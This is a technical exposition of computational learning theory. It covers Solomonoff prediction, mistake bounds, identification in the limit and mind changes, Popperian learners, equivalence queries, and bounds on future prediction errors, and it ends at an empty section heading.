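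Neth's dilemma of 2023 is that supporters of M can answer either of two objections, but not both at once. When critics say that M is incomputable, supporters answer that one can use a computable approximation. When critics say that M depends on the choice of universal machine, supporters answer that the predictions of different machines converge when the data are computable. But this convergence holds for M and need not hold for its computable approximations.

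Time-limited learners show how this can happen. Let A be such a learner, and let B be another on a different machine, with a time limit long enough for a program to generate A's opposite sequence. On that computable sequence, B's probability for the correct bit tends to 1, while A never gives that bit more than half of the total weight it assigns to the two possible bits, so the two learners disagree forever.

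If a target has a program that meets both learners' deadlines, both converge to the correct predictions, so supporters can reply that this kind of disagreement is limited. As the time limits grow, the learners cover more targets and converge to M, so in this sense a longer time limit gives a better approximation. However, someone with a finite amount of data cannot check whether the target is within both limits.

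Sterkenburg objects that the ideal gives too little guidance. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and time limits that make it an approximation of M, so saying that researchers are getting closer to M rules out no course of research. The ideal also does not determine which machine's M to approximate or which approximation will do better on the data at hand. Any approximation lacks the universal guarantee that made M the standard. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible.

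Supporters would add that simpler hypotheses should have more weight. Sterkenburg answers that every predictor favours data that are short in some code, so this principle rules out no predictor until its supporters say which codes are acceptable. Kosoy's learners use a specific measure of simplicity, so anyone can count the LZ77 factors in a data sample and check whether the mistake bound is low enough to be useful.

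## Turning an error bound into a program for the function

A predictor correctly predicts every remaining value of the target after its last mistake. If the predictor is a total computable function, a learner can use it to build a program for the target. Freivalds and colleagues describe the method for functions whose values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on arrive in order.

### From mistakes to mind changes

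The learner writes a program that first prints the values seen so far. The program then runs the predictor on those values, prints the guess as the next value, and adds it to the data. It repeats this forever, so every value it prints after the stored ones is the predictor's own guess.

The learner uses this program as its hypothesis as long as the program's output matches new data. When a value differs, the learner builds a new program from all the values seen so far.

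Suppose the predictor assumes that each step will be the same size as the last. After 2 and 4 it guesses 6, and when it has seen only one value, it guesses that value again. Let the target be 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on.

| Values stored in the program | Output of the program | First wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 … | the third (1 instead of 2) |
| 1 1 2 | 1 1 2 3 4 5 … | the fourth (3 instead of 4) |
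| 1 1 2 4 | 1 1 2 4 6 8 … | none |

The predictor makes two mistakes on this target, and the learner changes its mind twice. The two numbers are always equal because, as long as the program's output matches the data, the guesses it passes back to the predictor are the true values, so the program's first error occurs at the predictor's next mistake. If the predictor makes at most g mistakes, the learner therefore identifies the target in the limit with at most g mind changes.

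The final program may be much longer than necessary. If the predictor's last mistake comes in round 1,000,000, the program stores a million values, even if the target has a very short program. Identification in the limit accepts any correct program, however long.

With the predictor from the log₂ n theorem, this method needs about log₂ n mind changes to find a program for the n-th function of any enumerated class. Barzdiņš and Freivald showed that this is nearly the best possible. They constructed an enumerated class on which every learner needs at least log₂ n minus a constant mind changes for one of the first n functions.

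Their construction reserves groups of 2ᵏ functions for each learner. All functions in a group begin with the same values, then half continue with zeros and half with ones. One program cannot compute functions from both halves, so the learner must change its hypothesis on at least one of the two continuations. When it does, the construction splits that half in the same way. After k splits, the learner has changed its hypothesis k times.

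For finite automata, the learner can name an automaton instead of a general program. The vote among automaton graphs uses only a finite part of the list at a time, so a large automaton can carry it out, using its states to record which point the inputs have reached in each graph. The learner names this voting automaton and replaces it only after a mistake or when the vote requires more of the list. For a target with k states and an input alphabet of a letters, the number of mind changes has the same leading term as the number of mistakes, (a − 1)k log₂ k. The automaton the learner settles on gives the right outputs on the inputs that arrive, but it may have far more than k states.

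Barzdiņš used this in 1974 to reconstruct programs from records of their operation. The learner sees every instruction that a hidden program carries out on a series of inputs. It treats the results of yes-or-no tests as the input letters of an automaton, and the instructions between tests as the output letters. For a program with c test instructions, the number of mind changes has the leading term c log₂ c. According to Freivalds and colleagues, c is usually small, and a program for multiplying matrices has only three tests.

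### From mind changes back to mistakes

The conversion also works in reverse for some learners. Suppose a learner always names a total function that fits all the data so far. We can predict the next value by evaluating that function at the next input. If the prediction is wrong, the function no longer fits, so the learner has to name another, which counts as a mind change. There can therefore be no more mistakes than mind changes.

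If the named function were not total, the evaluation might run forever and give no prediction. If the learner could keep a hypothesis that the data had refuted, it could make many mistakes without a mind change. For example, a learner that compares its hypothesis with the data only every hundredth round can make 100 mistakes for each mind change.

Requiring hypotheses to fit the data limits which classes a computable learner can identify. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* cites a 1976 result by Rolf Wiehagen that some classes can be identified only by learners that sometimes contradict data they have already seen. To check that a program fits the data, a learner has to run it, and the program may never halt.

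### Naming a program or an index

The voting learner ends up with a correct program, but this program doesn't give the target's index in the list. To find the index, the learner would have to recognise which listed function the program computes, and no general procedure can do this. Always guessing the first listed function that fits the data so far does give an index, but it can take about n mind changes.

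Barzdiņš proved in 1974 that for some lists no method is much better. For each learner, the list contains groups of functions that begin with the same code and continue with zeros. As soon as the learner outputs the index of function m in the group while the data are still zeros, all later values of function m are set to one, so the guess is wrong for data that continue with zeros.

If the learner never names some function in the group, that function stays at zero forever and the learner fails to identify it. A successful learner must therefore name every function in the group while the data are still zeros. With 2ᵏ functions in the group, it makes at least 2ᵏ − 1 mind changes by the time it names the last one.

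Each learner gets such groups at regular intervals in the list, so for large enough n it changes its mind at least cn times, where c is 1/16 for the first learner in the construction and 1/64 for the second. With much longer groups, every learner needs n − O(√n) mind changes for infinitely many n.

The functions themselves are very simple, and only the index is hard to find. Each function begins with a run of ones, a zero, another run of ones and then zeros, and may finally switch back to ones. A predictor that repeats the last value makes at most four mistakes on any of them, so a learner can find a correct program with at most four mind changes.

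No fixed fraction of n is a lower bound on mind changes for every learner. For any c > 0, Freivalds and colleagues describe a learner that needs at most c × n mind changes for infinitely many n. It uses an estimate of how many of the first n listed functions are distinct, and computes their values until it has found nearly that many different functions. Only a small proportion can then still be mistaken for duplicates.

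### When a program can recognise duplicates

If a program can decide whether any two indices stand for the same function, the number of mind changes can grow as slowly as one likes. The learner divides the list into blocks, each far longer than the one before. It removes the duplicates from the first block and calculates how many values it needs to tell the remaining functions apart. It then waits for those values. At most one function in the block still fits, and the learner names that function. If later data refute it, the learner does the same with all the functions up to the end of the second block.

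One example is the list of all finite bit strings, shorter ones first, each followed by infinitely many zeros. Two strings give the same function exactly when they differ only in trailing zeros, so a program can recognise duplicates. The first block ends at function 1,000 and the second at function 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The learner begins with an arbitrary index and waits for nine values, which are enough to distinguish all the functions in the first block. If it needs the second block, it waits for 3,321 values. It makes at most two mind changes on any of the first 10¹⁰⁰⁰ functions.

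A predictor cannot avoid mistakes by waiting, because it has to answer in every round. On this list, every predictor makes at least 3,320 mistakes on at least one of the same functions. The waiting learner cannot be turned into a better predictor, because the index it names while it waits may contradict the data.

Freivalds and colleagues prove that if the number of prediction mistakes on a class of functions can be made to grow as slowly as one likes, then some predictor, possibly an uncomputable one, stays within a single finite mistake bound for every function in the class. A program can calculate the smallest number of mistakes that any predictor can guarantee on the first p functions and the first q inputs, because it only has to compare finitely many strategies. If these numbers grow without limit, no predictor can stay within a bound that grows more slowly.

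### Choosing the index at random

A learner that chooses its index at random needs far fewer mind changes, even if the list has duplicates that no program can recognise. Podnieks (1977), in *Probabilistic program synthesis*, proved that ln n + o(log n) mind changes are enough for the n-th function and that this bound is the best possible. The o(log n) term becomes negligible compared with log n as n grows.

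The learner gives every listed function a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. Among the functions that fit the data, it chooses an index at random with probability proportional to the function's weight. It keeps that index until a value refutes it, then chooses again from the functions that still fit.

Suppose there are 1,000 functions of equal weight and the data refute all but the target, one at a time. When j functions remain, the learner's current index is equally likely to be any of them, so the next refutation forces a mind change with probability 1/j. The expected number of mind changes is therefore 1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/2, or about 6.5, whereas a learner that tries the functions in order can need 999.

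In general, the probability of a mind change is the fraction of the surviving weight that the new value refutes. As in the proof for random guesses with M, these fractions add up to at most ln(1/pₙ), where pₙ is the target's weight. If the weights shrink slightly faster than 1/n, this bound is ln n plus smaller terms. Podnieks also showed that mind changes in different rounds are independent events, so the probability that the actual number of mind changes exceeds this bound by more than a smaller term tends to zero as n grows.

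One can prove the lower bound by adapting the construction in which functions switch from zeros to ones. When j functions still output zeros, the learner must eventually name at least one of them with a probability of about 1/j or more. That function then switches to ones. Repeating this until one function remains forces an average of about 1/j + 1/(j − 1) + … + 1/2 mind changes, which is close to ln j.

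| What the learner has to name | Mind changes that suffice for the n-th function | Leading term for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct program | log₂ n plus smaller terms | 20 |
| The index, without randomness | n | 1,000,000 |
| The index, with randomness | ln n plus smaller terms, with probability tending to 1 | 14 |
| The index, if a program can recognise duplicates | as slow-growing as one likes | 1, if the first block is long enough |

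### Why this cannot work for all computable functions

The conversion cannot use M as its predictor, even though a learner that predicts with M makes at most k + O(1) mistakes on every computable sequence. It needs a program that runs the predictor, and M is incomputable. Someone who could look up M's predictions could follow all the steps, but the resulting program would also have to consult M, so it would not be an ordinary program for the target.

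No other method works, because Gold proved that no computable learner identifies every total computable function in the limit. The proof can assume that the learner always answers. If a learner doesn't, one can replace it with a learner that, in round n, runs the original for n steps and outputs the last hypothesis the original produced. The replacement converges to the same hypothesis and makes at most one extra mind change.

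Any finite data can be continued with zeros forever or with ones forever. These continuations give two different computable functions, so a learner that identifies both must change its current hypothesis on at least one of them. A program can run the learner on both continuations in parallel until the learner changes its hypothesis on one. The program then adds that continuation's values up to that point to the data and repeats the search.

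If every search succeeds, the result is a computable function on which the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often. If a search never ends, the learner keeps one hypothesis for two different functions, and that hypothesis is wrong for at least one of them. Either way, the learner fails to identify some computable function.

The argument requires a computable learner because the program that builds the function has to run the learner. As Belot notes, a reasoner without computational limits can identify any function in a countable class by listing the class's members and following the first one that fits the data so far. The total computable functions form a countable class, but no program can list them.

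### Prediction among the criteria of success

A computable learner can identify many classes that no total computable predictor can predict with finitely many mistakes. These classes lie between the enumerated classes and the class of all computable functions. A total computable predictor can make finitely many mistakes on each target only if some enumerated class contains all the targets. Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, relate this to Karl Popper's principle that scientific explanations should be open to refutation. They call a learner Popperian if, whatever data it receives, it names only programs that halt on every input. Because these programs always halt, anyone can test them against any value.

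Popperian learners identify exactly the classes that total computable predictors can predict. The conversion turns a predictor into a Popperian learner because a program that extends the data with a total predictor's guesses always halts. Conversely, the hypotheses that a Popperian learner outputs on all possible finite data form an enumerated class that contains every target.

In terms of running time, a class is predictable exactly when there is a computable function t such that each target has a program that takes at most t(x) steps on all but finitely many inputs x. Zeugmann and Zilles credit this result to Barzdiņš and Freivald. For an enumerated class, t(x) can be the longest running time on input x among the first x functions listed. Conversely, given t, one can list every program with every possible allowance for exceptional inputs, and output 0 whenever a program exceeds its limit.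 Every total computable predictor therefore has the same kind of limitation as the time-limited versions of M.

A total computable function f is self-describing if its first value, f(0), is the number of a program for f. A learner can identify any such function by reading f(0) and outputting it as its only guess. But Zeugmann and Zilles show that no enumerated class contains all these functions.

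Their proof uses the recursion theorem, which implies that a program can use its own number in its calculations. So for any total computable function g, some program prints its own number and then g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on. This program computes a self-describing function. If some program listed all the self-describing functions, deleting the first value of each would give a list of all total computable functions, which no program can produce.

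Every total computable predictor therefore makes infinitely many mistakes on some self-describing function. A predictor that runs program number f(0) on the next input makes no mistakes on these functions after the first value, but it is not total. The program always halts when the data come from a self-describing function, but it may run forever on other data, and a total predictor must give an output on all data.

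Belot's lesson for philosophers from results of this kind is that computable learners can predict some classes that searching a list for the first fitting hypothesis cannot handle, even though that method seems fully general if one ignores computation. Computable Bayesian learners can match other computable learners on binary sequences, but their predictions need not become confident, however much data they receive.

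**Predictors that do not always answer.** *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 1* (Podnieks, 1974) compares criteria for prediction with criteria for finding programs. Case and colleagues credit Podnieks with results on two weaker forms of prediction.

One form of prediction requires the predictor to answer only on data from a target in the class. A learner can still turn such a predictor into a program for the target. It checks all the earlier guesses, finds the last wrong one and outputs the program built at that point. This works for every target in the class, so every class that is predictable in this sense is identifiable in the limit.

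The reverse is false. A simplified version of Case and colleagues' example has two kinds of functions:

- functions whose values never fall, with f(0) the number of a program for f, and
- functions whose values fall exactly once, to the number of a program for f.

A learner can guess that f(0) is the number of a program for the function until the values fall, then guess the value they fall to, so it changes its mind at most once. But every computable predictor fails on some function in this class. To show this, we construct an increasing function whose first value is the number of its own program and whose later values each exceed the predictor's guess. If the predictor always answers, this function is in the class and the predictor is wrong about every value after the first. If the predictor fails to answer at some point, we can extend the values so far with a fall to the number of a program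 for the extended function. That function is also in the class, and the predictor fails to answer at the same point on it.

The other weaker form also lets the predictor give no answer in some rounds, as long as there are only finitely many of them and it is right in every round after some point. The learner can no longer check earlier guesses, because it cannot tell a slow calculation from one that never ends. It can still build a new program after every value, and from some round on all these programs are correct, but they may be different every time.

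Case and Smith called this kind of success behaviourally correct identification. It drops Gold's requirement that the learner eventually settle on a single correct program. A behaviourally correct learner can also be turned into a predictor by running its latest program on the next input. The same classes of functions are therefore learnable under both criteria, and Barzdiņš showed that these include some that no computable learner identifies in the limit.

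Case and Smith also studied learners whose final program may be wrong on up to m inputs. Each increase in m makes more classes learnable. Popperian learners, whose programs always halt, can eliminate these errors with more mind changes, because they eventually see each wrong value and can correct it. A Popperian learner with at most n mind changes and m wrong values can be converted into one with no wrong values and at most (n + 1)(m + 1) − 1 mind changes. For example, a learner with one mind change and four wrong values can be converted into one with no wrong values and at most nine mind changes.

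If the learner may keep changing programs forever, and each program may be wrong on any finite number of inputs, it can learn every total computable function. Leo Harrington proved this, and Case and colleagues give a method. On input y, the learner's program runs the candidate programs for a time that grows with y, then outputs the value at y of the lowest-numbered candidate that has reproduced all the data in that time. Once the data rule out every candidate numbered below the first correct one, the learner's program is right for every y large enough to give that correct candidate time to reproduce the data.

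This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument, because the learner doesn't provide a successful predictor. Each program it outputs may be wrong on finitely many inputs, and the next input may always be one of them.

The union of two predictable classes is also predictable, because a program can merge their lists. The same is not always true of identification. Zeugmann and Zilles consider learners that name only total programs on data from the class. Such learners can identify the self-describing functions or the functions that are zero on all but finitely many inputs, but no single one can identify both classes. Any finite data could come from a function that is zero from then on, so a learner for both classes would have to name total programs on all data. That would make it Popperian, and Popperian learners cannot identify the self-describing functions.

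### Functions on inputs in any order

When a function's values arrive in order, they eventually reveal every wrong value the current program gives. This need not happen in Littlestone's prediction game, where an opponent chooses the inputs and may present the same one forever. A learner can then stop making mistakes while it is still wrong about every other input. A mistake bound therefore leads to identification only if something ensures that the remaining errors are eventually revealed.

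Littlestone links the mistake bound to learning from equivalence queries, which Dana Angluin studied. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a function to a teacher who knows the target. The teacher either confirms that the function is correct or gives a counterexample, an input on which the proposal and the target differ.

A deterministic predictor always has a current hypothesis, the function that gives its prediction for each possible next input. The learner proposes this function. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner gives that input to the predictor, which updates. The learner then proposes the new hypothesis. Each counterexample is a mistake by the predictor, so if the predictor makes at most m mistakes, the learner identifies the target within m + 1 queries.

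Take the eight threshold functions that are 0 below c and 1 from c onward, with c from 1 to 8. Suppose the target has c = 6, and the learner uses the halving algorithm and predicts 0 when the vote is tied.

| Proposal | Teacher's reply | Thresholds that remain |
|---|---|---|
| c = 5 | wrong at input 5, where the target is 0 | 6, 7, 8 |
| c = 7 | wrong at input 6, where the target is 1 | 6 |
| c = 6 | correct | 6 |

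The learner makes two mistakes and three queries. Since the halving algorithm makes at most three mistakes on these functions, four queries are always enough. The teacher's confirmation also shows that the learner has finished, whereas a learner that identifies in the limit may never be able to determine this.

Conversely, a learner that uses equivalence queries can be turned into a predictor. The predictor uses the learner's latest proposal until it makes a mistake, then gives the learner that input as a counterexample. It makes no more mistakes than the learner makes queries. Together, the two conversions imply that the smallest number of queries guaranteed to identify the target and the smallest possible mistake bound differ by at most one.

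Littlestone notes that the learner must be free to propose functions outside the class. For example, a class might contain 1,000 functions, each equal to 1 at a different one of 1,000 inputs and 0 at the others. The halving algorithm first proposes the function that is 0 everywhere, which isn't in the class. The counterexample is the input where the target is 1, so the second proposal is correct. If the learner may propose only members of the class, the teacher can answer each wrong proposal with the input where that proposal is 1. This rules out only one function, so the learner can make 999 wrong proposals. As with indices, identification can take many more errors because the learner must name an item from the list.

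The proposals also need not have a short description. A learner can submit the predictor's current state, as long as the teacher can work out the predictor's answer to each input from it. For Winnow, this state is a list of weights. In the earlier example with 1,000 attributes, five of them relevant, Winnow makes at most 101 mistakes, so 102 queries are enough to identify the target.

Without such a teacher, the learner can test its hypotheses on random inputs with known answers. This gives a weaker result, a function that is probably right on most inputs, and Littlestone cites a conversion of this kind by Angluin. Suppose the learner accepts a hypothesis only if it is right on 1,000 fresh random inputs. A hypothesis that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs has at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing this test. Winnow needs at most 102 such tests, so the chance of accepting a hypothesis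 this bad is below half a percent, and the learner uses at most 102,000 examples.

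## What the error count leaves unknown

A teacher who answers equivalence queries tells the learner when it has found the target, but in the prediction game the learner only finds out whether each guess was right. Suppose the learner knows it will make at most 100 mistakes. It has made 60 and has been right for the last million rounds. It may never make another mistake, or it may make up to 40 more.

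A learner that predicts with M is worse off, because its bound of k + O(1) depends on a target it doesn't know. For any data seen so far, some computable sequence begins with those data and continues with the opposite of the learner's next guess.

### The last mistake

In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's*, Putnam (1961) studied procedures that may change their answer to a yes-or-no question finitely many times. As with identification in the limit, the last answer is always correct, but the procedure does not indicate that it is the last.

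A procedure can guess whether a certain program halts by answering "no", running the program, and changing its answer to "yes" if the program halts. A "yes" is final. If the program runs forever, "no" was right from the start, but nothing ever confirms it. Putnam compares this with induction as Hume described it. Someone who always bets on the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and eventually sticks to the right answer, but may never be sure of it.

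For some questions, the number of changes has a fixed limit. To find out whether exactly one of two programs halts, a procedure can start with "no", switch to "yes" when one of them halts, and switch back if the other halts too. After two changes the answer is certain. Putnam proves that such a limit exists exactly when the question can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from finitely many simpler ones, each of which a program can confirm if the answer is "yes".

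A mistake bound guarantees that a learner will make no more errors only once it has made as many as the bound allows. With 1,024 hypotheses, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, so the tenth is certain to be the last. If it makes only three, it may never be possible to tell that the third was the last, because several hypotheses may fit the data forever.

### When the last mistake comes

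The mistake bound also doesn't limit how late a mistake can occur. A learner that makes finitely many mistakes on every computable sequence makes finitely many on the sequence of all zeros. Let R be the round of its last mistake there. After round R, it predicts 0 for as long as it has seen only zeros. Now consider a sequence of N zeros followed by ones forever, where N is at least R. The learner predicts 0 in round N + 1, when the first 1 arrives, and is wrong.

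N can be enormous even if the sequence has a short description. For example, a program can simulate a small Turing machine, printing a 0 for each step and ones after the machine halts, so that N is the machine's running time. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that a halting machine with n states and two tape symbols can take on a tape of zeros. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved the value for five states with a proof assistant, after sorting 181,385,789 machines into those that halt and those that don't.

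The table compares these running times with the number of bits needed to write a machine's instructions. A machine with six states has twelve instructions. Each instruction specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and either a next state or a halt, so there are 28 possibilities for each.

| States | Bits for the instructions | Longest run before halting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 |
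| 4 | 35 | 107 |
| 5 | 46 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 58 | more than 2↑↑↑5 |

The number 2↑↑↑5 is a power tower of 2s whose height is the value of another tower of 65,536 twos. The record six-state machine gives a sequence whose description length is at most 58 bits plus a constant, so a learner that predicts with M makes at most about that many mistakes on it. Unless R is just as large, one of those mistakes comes after more than 2↑↑↑5 correct predictions in a row.

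For targets with a description of at most k bits, no computable function of k bounds the round of the learner's last mistake. Suppose b(k) were such a function. We could then decide whether any program p halts. Consider the sequence that has a 0 for each step p runs and 1s after p halts. If p has ℓ bits, this sequence has a description of at most ℓ + c bits, for a fixed c. If p halts after N steps, either N is less than R or the learner is wrong in round N + 1, in which case N is less than b(ℓ + c). Either way, p halts within R + b(ℓ + c) steps, so if it were still running after that many, it would never halt. Since no program can decide this for every p, b cannot be computable. Blanchard and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why no program can compute S(n) for every n.

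The same problem arises with a computable predictor, so M's incomputability is not the cause. The sequences in this argument can form an enumerated class if each program that never halts corresponds to the all-zeros sequence. The computable weighted vote makes about log₂ n mistakes on the n-th sequence, but no computable function of n bounds when the last mistake occurs.

Even someone who knows the target's program may be unable to tell whether the learner will make another mistake. On 30 October 2026, a list described in bbchallenge's *BB(6)* still contained 1,303 six-state machines that nobody had proved either to halt or to run forever. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine's sequence is all zeros and the learner makes no mistake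 after round R. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms then cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that a 1 will never appear.

A smaller hypothesis class can give more information about when errors occur. After 10,000 independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, for example, the observed share of heads is typically within about half a percentage point of the true probability. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that M covers too many sources to allow a similarly useful statement about a particular round.

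### Inputs that never come up

A learner that remembers the label of each input it has seen makes at most one mistake if the same input comes up forever, but it learns nothing about the rest of the target f. Suppose the class contains all 1,024 ways of labelling ten inputs with 0 or 1. After a million rounds with the first input, 512 functions still fit, and they include every labelling of the other nine inputs. If the opponent then presents those nine, it can force nine more mistakes.

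Varied inputs may have the same gap. Suppose the inputs are all even numbers, and all are labelled 0. One program labels every number 0, and another labels even numbers 0 and odd numbers 1. Both are right in every round, so the ratio of their weights in M_on never changes. If the learner is then asked about an odd number, its answer depends on the weights it started with. Schubert, in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (1974), describes it as a general feature of induction that any unchecked consequence of a generalisation may turn out to be false.

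The error bound is the same whether the inputs are informative or not. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) notes that Solomonoff's bound also holds if every probability may depend on additional inputs, and asks whether those inputs could lower the bound. If the learner has all the inputs from the start, it can weight each source by the length of its shortest program given the inputs, and this length replaces k in the bound. If the inputs arrive one at a time, the weights would keep changing, and the mixture may no longer be a semimeasure.

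### Many programs for one sequence

M can predict a sequence without its weight concentrating on a single program. Suppose that on some machine the program "write 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds" is 40 bits long, and "start with 1, then always write the opposite of the last bit" is 45. Both print the same sequence, so the first has 32 times the weight of the second after every round. The probability M gives the correct next bit approaches 1, but M's weight remains divided among all the programs that print the target.

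Finding the shortest correct program can be harder than finding a correct one. On an enumerated class, the voting learner eventually settles on a correct program. Confirming that no shorter one exists would require ruling out every shorter program on the universal machine. A wrong value rules a program out, but some programs match the first 1,000 values and then run forever on the next input. These programs never give a wrong value, and the learner cannot distinguish them from programs that are merely slow.

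Schubert measures the difficulty by counting limits. Take the shortest program that reproduces the first n values within t steps each.

1. Keep n fixed and let t grow. Slow programs get time to finish, and the choice settles on the shortest program that reproduces the first n values.
2. Let n grow. These choices settle on a shortest program for the whole target.

A computer can carry out the first step as a trial-and-error procedure, but the second step needs the final answers of infinitely many such procedures. If n and t grow together instead, the right program may be too slow for infinitely many n, and the learner may never stop changing its guess. Schubert notes that one limit is not enough in general, which follows from Gold's work. If every program on the machine halts on every input, one limit is enough, because the learner can run each candidate and check for a wrong value.

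Schubert imagines a growing community of thinkers in place of the two limits. The i-th thinker looks for the shortest program that gives the first i values correctly and has not yet been wrong on any other input. All but finitely many of the thinkers eventually settle on a correct program, but there is no general method for finding out which ones have.

### Predicting with the shortest program

A learner can also predict directly from the length of the shortest program. For data x, let m(x) be 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. This is the largest of the program weights that M(x) adds up. The learner uses m(xb)/m(x) as its value for the next bit b.

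Hutter shows that if the target has a program of k bits, m gives the correct bit the value 1 in all but at most k rounds. M has no such property. But m is not a semimeasure, and it can also give the wrong bit the value 1 in the same round, which leaves the learner with a tie. Over all rounds, M's probabilities for the wrong bit add up to at most about k ln 2, while Hutter's corresponding limit for m is 2ᵏ. For a target with a 500-bit program, this limit would allow ties in 2⁵⁰⁰ rounds. Hutter also proves a limit proportional to k³, but the constant depends on the universal machine and can be exponentially large, as on the machine with 64-bit programs that mispredict a run of zeros.

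Random data cause a different problem. All values of m are powers of 1/2, so after normalisation the probability of heads must be one of …, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, …. The closest of these to 70% is 2/3, so for the 70% coin the prediction is wrong by at least 3.3 percentage points in every round, while M's probability converges to 70% with probability 1.

Errors of this size can affect decisions. One of Hutter's examples amounts to the following choice, for a place where it rains on 40% of days:

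| Action | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go out unprepared | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Take precautions | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0.667 | 0.4 |

Precautions are best only when the probability of rain is between 37.5% and about 44%. The normalised values of m jump from 1/3 to 1/2, skipping that range, so a learner that uses them never takes precautions. It loses an extra 0.025 per day on average, or 250 over 10,000 days, and the total grows in proportion to time.

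An earlier paper, *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, concluded that in the great majority of cases the shortest program dominates M enough to be used for prediction. Hutter accepts the underlying theorem, that on random data the values of m stay within a constant factor of the true probabilities, but this is too weak to determine which outcome is more likely. If heads has probability 0.7 and tails 0.3, values of 0.35 and 0.6 are each within a factor of 2 of the true probabilities, yet they rank tails above heads. Hutter does not suggest that m fails on sequences that occur in practice. For those, mild additional assumptions might be enough to prove that it predicts well.

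### Errors that cost more than others

A mistake bound counts every wrong prediction as one mistake, whatever the consequences. Suppose each round is a day, 0 means a dam holds, and 1 means it has failed. A learner that predicts 0 until the dam fails, and 1 after that, makes one mistake. Another learner gives twenty false alarms and then predicts the failure correctly. If a false alarm does 1 unit of damage and an unpredicted failure does 10,000, the first learner's one mistake does 500 times as much damage as the second learner's twenty.

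Choosing the prediction with the lowest expected loss is only a partial remedy, because the learner still gives no warning if the dam fails late enough. With these losses, the learner should give an alarm whenever the probability of failure is above about 1 in 10,000. On an unbroken run of zeros, M's probability of a 1 tends to zero, so the alarms eventually stop. Assigning a larger loss to a failure delays this but doesn't prevent it, as long as the loss is finite and stays the same.

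Hutter's bounds for general losses assume that every loss lies between 0 and 1. The extra loss in a round is the learner's expected loss minus that of a predictor that knows the source. The expected sum of the squares of these extra losses is at most 2k ln 2 plus a constant. For k = 100, leaving out the constant, this is about 139, which allows 138 rounds in which the learner suffers the maximum loss and the informed predictor loses nothing. To apply the bound to the dam, we have to divide all losses by 10,000 so that they fall between 0 and 1. The bound on these scaled losses doesn't depend on how much harm a loss of 1 represents.

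### Errors still to come

A person in the middle of a sequence cares about future mistakes more than past ones. Let x be the first l symbols of the data, and let K(μ|x) be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes the source μ when it has x as an additional input. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber prove that

Σ E[sₜ | x] ≤ (K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2 + O(1),

where the sum runs over all rounds t after round l, and sₜ is the sum of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones. If μ is a computable sequence, the halving argument turns their theorem into a bound on mistakes: a learner that predicts the likeliest symbol makes at most K(μ|x) + K(l) + O(1) more.

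Suppose every symbol is a 512 × 512 pixel picture in 16.8 million colours, and the same picture repeats forever. If the picture has no regularities, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so the total bound allows about 6.3 million mistakes. Once the picture has appeared, a short program can copy it from the data, and the new bound allows only a constant number of further mistakes.

The sequence of N zeros followed by ones shows why the bound needs the term K(l). After N zeros, K(μ|x) is small, since a short program can count the zeros in x and print ones from then on. This does not improve M's prediction, because every length is the current length at some point and the zeros do not distinguish N from the others. No sequence can begin with more than one of the strings 1, 01, 001 and so on, so their values under M add up to at most 1, and M's probability of a 1 after N zeros is at most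 a constant times 2^(−K(N)). If N has no short description, M assigns a probability close to 1 to another 0 just before the first 1.

M can also predict poorly when the past data are untypical of their source, as when a fair coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row. Such a run is so unlikely that it hardly affects the average in Solomonoff's total bound, so the bound gives little assurance about M's predictions once the run has occurred.

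Chernov and colleagues therefore give a second bound that depends on how untypical the data are. They measure this by the randomness deficiency d = log₂(M(x)/μ(x)), which is about 1,000 for the run of tails. The second bound replaces K(l) with K(d), with d rounded up to a whole number. It also replaces K(μ|x) with a stricter measure, for which the program may read only an initial part of the data and must give the same result however the data continue. This prevents the program from using information encoded in the length of the data.

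The digit-doubling code from the first section describes the number 1,000 in 22 bits, so after the run of tails, the expected sum of future squared errors is at most about 15 plus a constant.

The second bound can be much lower than the first. For example, if a sequence endlessly repeats n zeros followed by a 1, and the shortest description of n has 1,000 bits, the first bound allows about 1,000 more mistakes after one complete block. But a program can find n by counting the zeros before the first 1, so the stricter measure is only a constant. Since μ(x) is 1 and M(x) is about 2^(−1000), d is about −1,000, and the second bound allows about 22 more mistakes plus a constant.

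The second bound does not grow with l on data that are random for μ. Chernov and Hutter conjectured that the expected future error on such data, measured by relative entropy, tends to zero. This error grows without limit on some special sequences.

A learner can't use either bound to calculate how many mistakes remain, because evaluating it requires knowing μ. With a finite list, the learner can do better. If the halving algorithm has eight hypotheses left, it will make at most three more mistakes, whichever of them is the target. More generally, if the true source holds a share w of a mixture's current weight, the expected sum of future squared errors is at most ln(1/w). For a short list of coins, a learner can compute each coin's share and the limit that would apply if that coin were the true source. It can't do this for M, because a source's share depends on M(x), which no program can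 compute exactly.

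## What the guarantee assumes about the world

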